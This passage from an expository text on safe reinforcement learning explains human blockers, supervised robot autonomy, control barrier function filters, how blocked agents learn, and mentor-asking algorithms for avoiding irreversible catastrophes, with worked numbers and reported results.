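In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were collected, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time. Catastrophes were this frequent because an untrained agent keeps trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

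The formula implies that collecting enough examples for the Blocker can take longer when the agent learns quickly, because it makes fewer dangerous attempts. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting an agent seek out catastrophes while the person is still watching, or calling the person back only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The second idea requires a program that always calls the person when it should.

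These estimates date from 2017, and robots now learn some tasks in about an hour of practice. But *UniIntervene++* points out that most systems that use takeovers still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In its method, a program learns when to step in and which correction to make while the robot is learning the task.

### Slow reactions and lapses of attention

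A person can block an action only if there is time to react. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down and chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Many real accidents can't be avoided that late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and half a second's delay adds another 10. Abel and colleagues mention the same difficulty with momentum. A person overseeing the car must recognise the danger well before the collision, which takes much more understanding than spotting an obstacle directly ahead.

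One remedy is to have a person check each action before the robot carries it out. In SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), a method that Emmanuel Senft and colleagues developed for robots that interact with people, a supervisor sees each proposed action and can let it pass, cancel it or choose another. *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes a robot that plays a game with a child about which animals eat which. The robot might propose moving the eagle to the rat, and an adult with a tablet can stop it. The harm to avoid here is mostly social, and random exploration is unacceptable because every action affects the child.

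*Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) compared SPARC with a method that used rewards and guidance, as in Sophie's Kitchen, and found that SPARC made learning faster and safer without giving the teacher a high workload. In *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018), a robot taught this way achieved educational outcomes similar to those of a robot fully controlled by a person, and both improved measures of children's play by 10% to 30% over a passive robot. Neither result shows how often a supervisor would miss a rare, serious mistake.

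Inattention is a particular risk in the version with the child, because if the supervisor doesn't react, the robot carries out the action and records a reward of +1. A distracted supervisor therefore lets a bad action through and also teaches the robot to repeat it. In the example state, a supervisor who misses one dangerous proposal in 20 leaves the softmax agent with a 0.4% chance of going down on each visit, or about 34% over 100 visits, before counting the effect of any wrong lessons.

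Treating silence as approval helped agents learn Pac-Man from volunteers' judgements, but mistakes in the game did no harm. Where actions can do serious harm, the designer can reverse the rule so that the robot acts only after explicit approval. A distracted supervisor then causes a delay instead of an accident. In a conversation or a game with a child, however, a long pause may spoil the interaction, so the stricter rule is better suited to the few actions that are dangerous.

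### Filters that correct the action

A program can check actions much faster than a person can. The humanoid robot in Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), *CBF-RL*, chooses 50 actions a second, so it would take 40 actions in the 0.8 seconds a person needed to judge one Pong frame. *CBF-RL* uses a control barrier function, a formula h that measures how far the robot is from danger. Its value is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall.

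The filter limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses, not the learning rate. With α = 2 per second, a robot one metre from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 10 centimetres it is 0.2. If the agent proposes a velocity that breaks the limit, the filter executes the closest velocity that respects it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the smallest change that keeps the action within the constraint. For example, if the robot is half a metre away and the agent proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

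The guarantee assumes continuous movement, but a simulated robot moves in small steps. Yang and colleagues prove that these steps add an error to the bound on h, and that this error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. With a finite step, the robot may go slightly past the edge, so a careful designer would leave a margin.

Here the person gives general advice once, in the form of h. The filter doesn't get tired or react late, but it protects only against what h describes. Yang and colleagues' robot finds obstacles with a depth camera and treats them as cylinders. If the camera missed a glass door, h would not include the door and the filter would let the robot walk into it. Combining a filter with a human supervisor helps when they miss different dangers, but neither protects against a danger that nobody has thought of and no sensor detects.

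### What a blocked agent learns

An agent that never experiences the consequences of an action may not learn to avoid it. What it does learn depends on how the system records the block. Suppose that the agent proposes going down, and a person stops it and sends it right instead. Going right earns no immediate reward and leads, as before, to a state worth 5. With α now the learning rate again, at 0.5, and γ = 0.9, there are three ways to record what happened:

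| What the system records | New value of down | New value of right | Chance of down on the next visit if the block is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went down, with the result of going right | 2.25 | 1 | 46% |
| The agent went right | 0 | 2.75 | 4% |
| The agent tried down, stayed in the same state and lost 200 | −99.1 | 1 | practically zero |

With the first method, the agent credits the fatal action, down, with the result of the safe one, right, so it learns to prefer down. With the second, it learns that right is good but learns nothing about down. With the third, which is Abel and colleagues' method, a tabular agent stops trying down after a single blocked attempt.

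Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that use neural networks. They trained agents to cross a two-dimensional space full of obstacles, with and without a filter, and with and without a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. The penalty grew with the size of the filter's correction. They tested each agent in 1,000 random layouts.

| Protection during training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
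|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent trained with no protection, probably because it had learned to rely on the corrections. The penalty solved most of this problem. With the filter off, agents trained with both forms of protection did about as well as those trained with the penalty alone, so the filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training. The combination did better, though, when the robot's movement was randomly disturbed, at 91.7% against 87.6%. The figures don't show how much results vary between training runs.

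Yang and colleagues used the same combination to train a humanoid robot in simulation. The real robot then avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its commands would have sent it into them, and climbed 30-centimetre steps that made an ordinarily trained policy stumble. This shows that an agent can learn to respect a limit, but not that a real robot can explore safely, because all the trial and error happened in simulation.

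An agent can also forget what it learned from penalties. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but no longer had a Blocker to prevent them. The rate of catastrophes fell and then levelled off above zero. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 80 episodes. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most likely action.

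The cause was most likely catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and later updates gradually overwrite what it learned about that danger. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues left the Blocker in place permanently. Penalties make an agent less dependent on blocking, but they don't replace it where even one failure is unacceptable.

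None of these signals includes the reason an action is dangerous. In Abel and colleagues' method, the agent can't distinguish a penalty given by a person from one given by the environment. Saunders and colleagues suggest that people also explain what would have caused the catastrophe, which takes longer but might let a Blocker learn from fewer examples.

### The cost of too much caution

A supervisor who blocks too many actions can keep the agent from learning the task. If the path to the right runs beside the fatal drop, a nervous supervisor might block moving right as well as moving down. The agent would then be safe but could never find the best action.

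False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic and a Blocker wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones, it makes about 1,000 unnecessary blocks for every necessary one. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by starting with a very low threshold for blocking and raising it until the agent could learn the game. This is practical, but the agent's progress doesn't measure the dangers that the higher threshold lets through.

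With a barrier function, the designer controls how cautious the robot is by choosing α. A robot that approaches a wall as fast as the filter allows takes 2.3 seconds to get from one metre to one centimetre away when α is 2, and 9.2 seconds when α is 0.5. The lower α leaves more time to cope with sensor errors.

Blocking can speed up learning by removing useless options. Saunders and colleagues' protected agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties. Abel and colleagues blocked a simulated taxi from dropping its passenger off in the wrong place, and both learning methods they tried earned more reward with this rule. Caution hurts performance mainly when the best way to do the task passes close to the danger.

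### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

All of these methods rely on someone knowing in advance, or noticing in time, which actions are dangerous. Researchers have studied mathematically whether an agent that starts without this knowledge could stay safe by asking for help, and whether it could eventually stop asking.

Exploration is not safe without help. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no learning method can guarantee a good result. Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or start again.

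*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The aim is for the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's to shrink to zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

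Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never does. The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. For example, suppose an agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. If the risk changes between neighbouring situations as fast as the proof allows, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

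The positive result needs further assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If two situations are a distance D apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds a risk of at most L × D, for some fixed number L.
- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** The mentor follows a fixed policy from a set that the agent knows, and this set is simple enough to learn from examples.
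- **The agent can recognise unfamiliar situations.** It can measure how far the present situation is from those in which it has already asked.

The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to propose an action. It then searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do and stores the answer for later comparisons. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. The agent also occasionally asks at random, and it updates the weights using only the answers to these random questions. Learning the mentor's policy limits how often the agent is wrong, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each error can do.

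The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this to tasks in which actions affect later situations and the agent must earn reward as well as stay safe. The agent is never reset, and there can be infinitely many states. The paper proves that the gap in total reward between mentor and agent and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. For this comparison, the mentor starts in the same state as the agent but follows their own path, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't count as successful for making the best of what is left.

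How often the agent has to ask depends on n, the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and some other factors, the bound on the share of steps with a question is 1/T^(1/(2n+2)):

| Quantities describing a situation | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Because of the missing factors, these are not forecasts, but the trend is clear. With one or two quantities, the agent soon acts mostly on its own, but with 100 it would still need help on most steps after a trillion steps. This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations closely enough that every new situation is near one already answered, and that takes more answers with each added quantity.

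Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Some steps take a great deal of computation, and the agent would need a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Existing detectors can fail as uncertainty measures did in the driving simulator, where they stayed low just before a safety violation. The theory also assumes that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, so it leaves out slow reactions and lapses of attention.

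It also measures the agent's safety relative to the mentor's. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor has about the same chance, however carefully it asks for advice. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.
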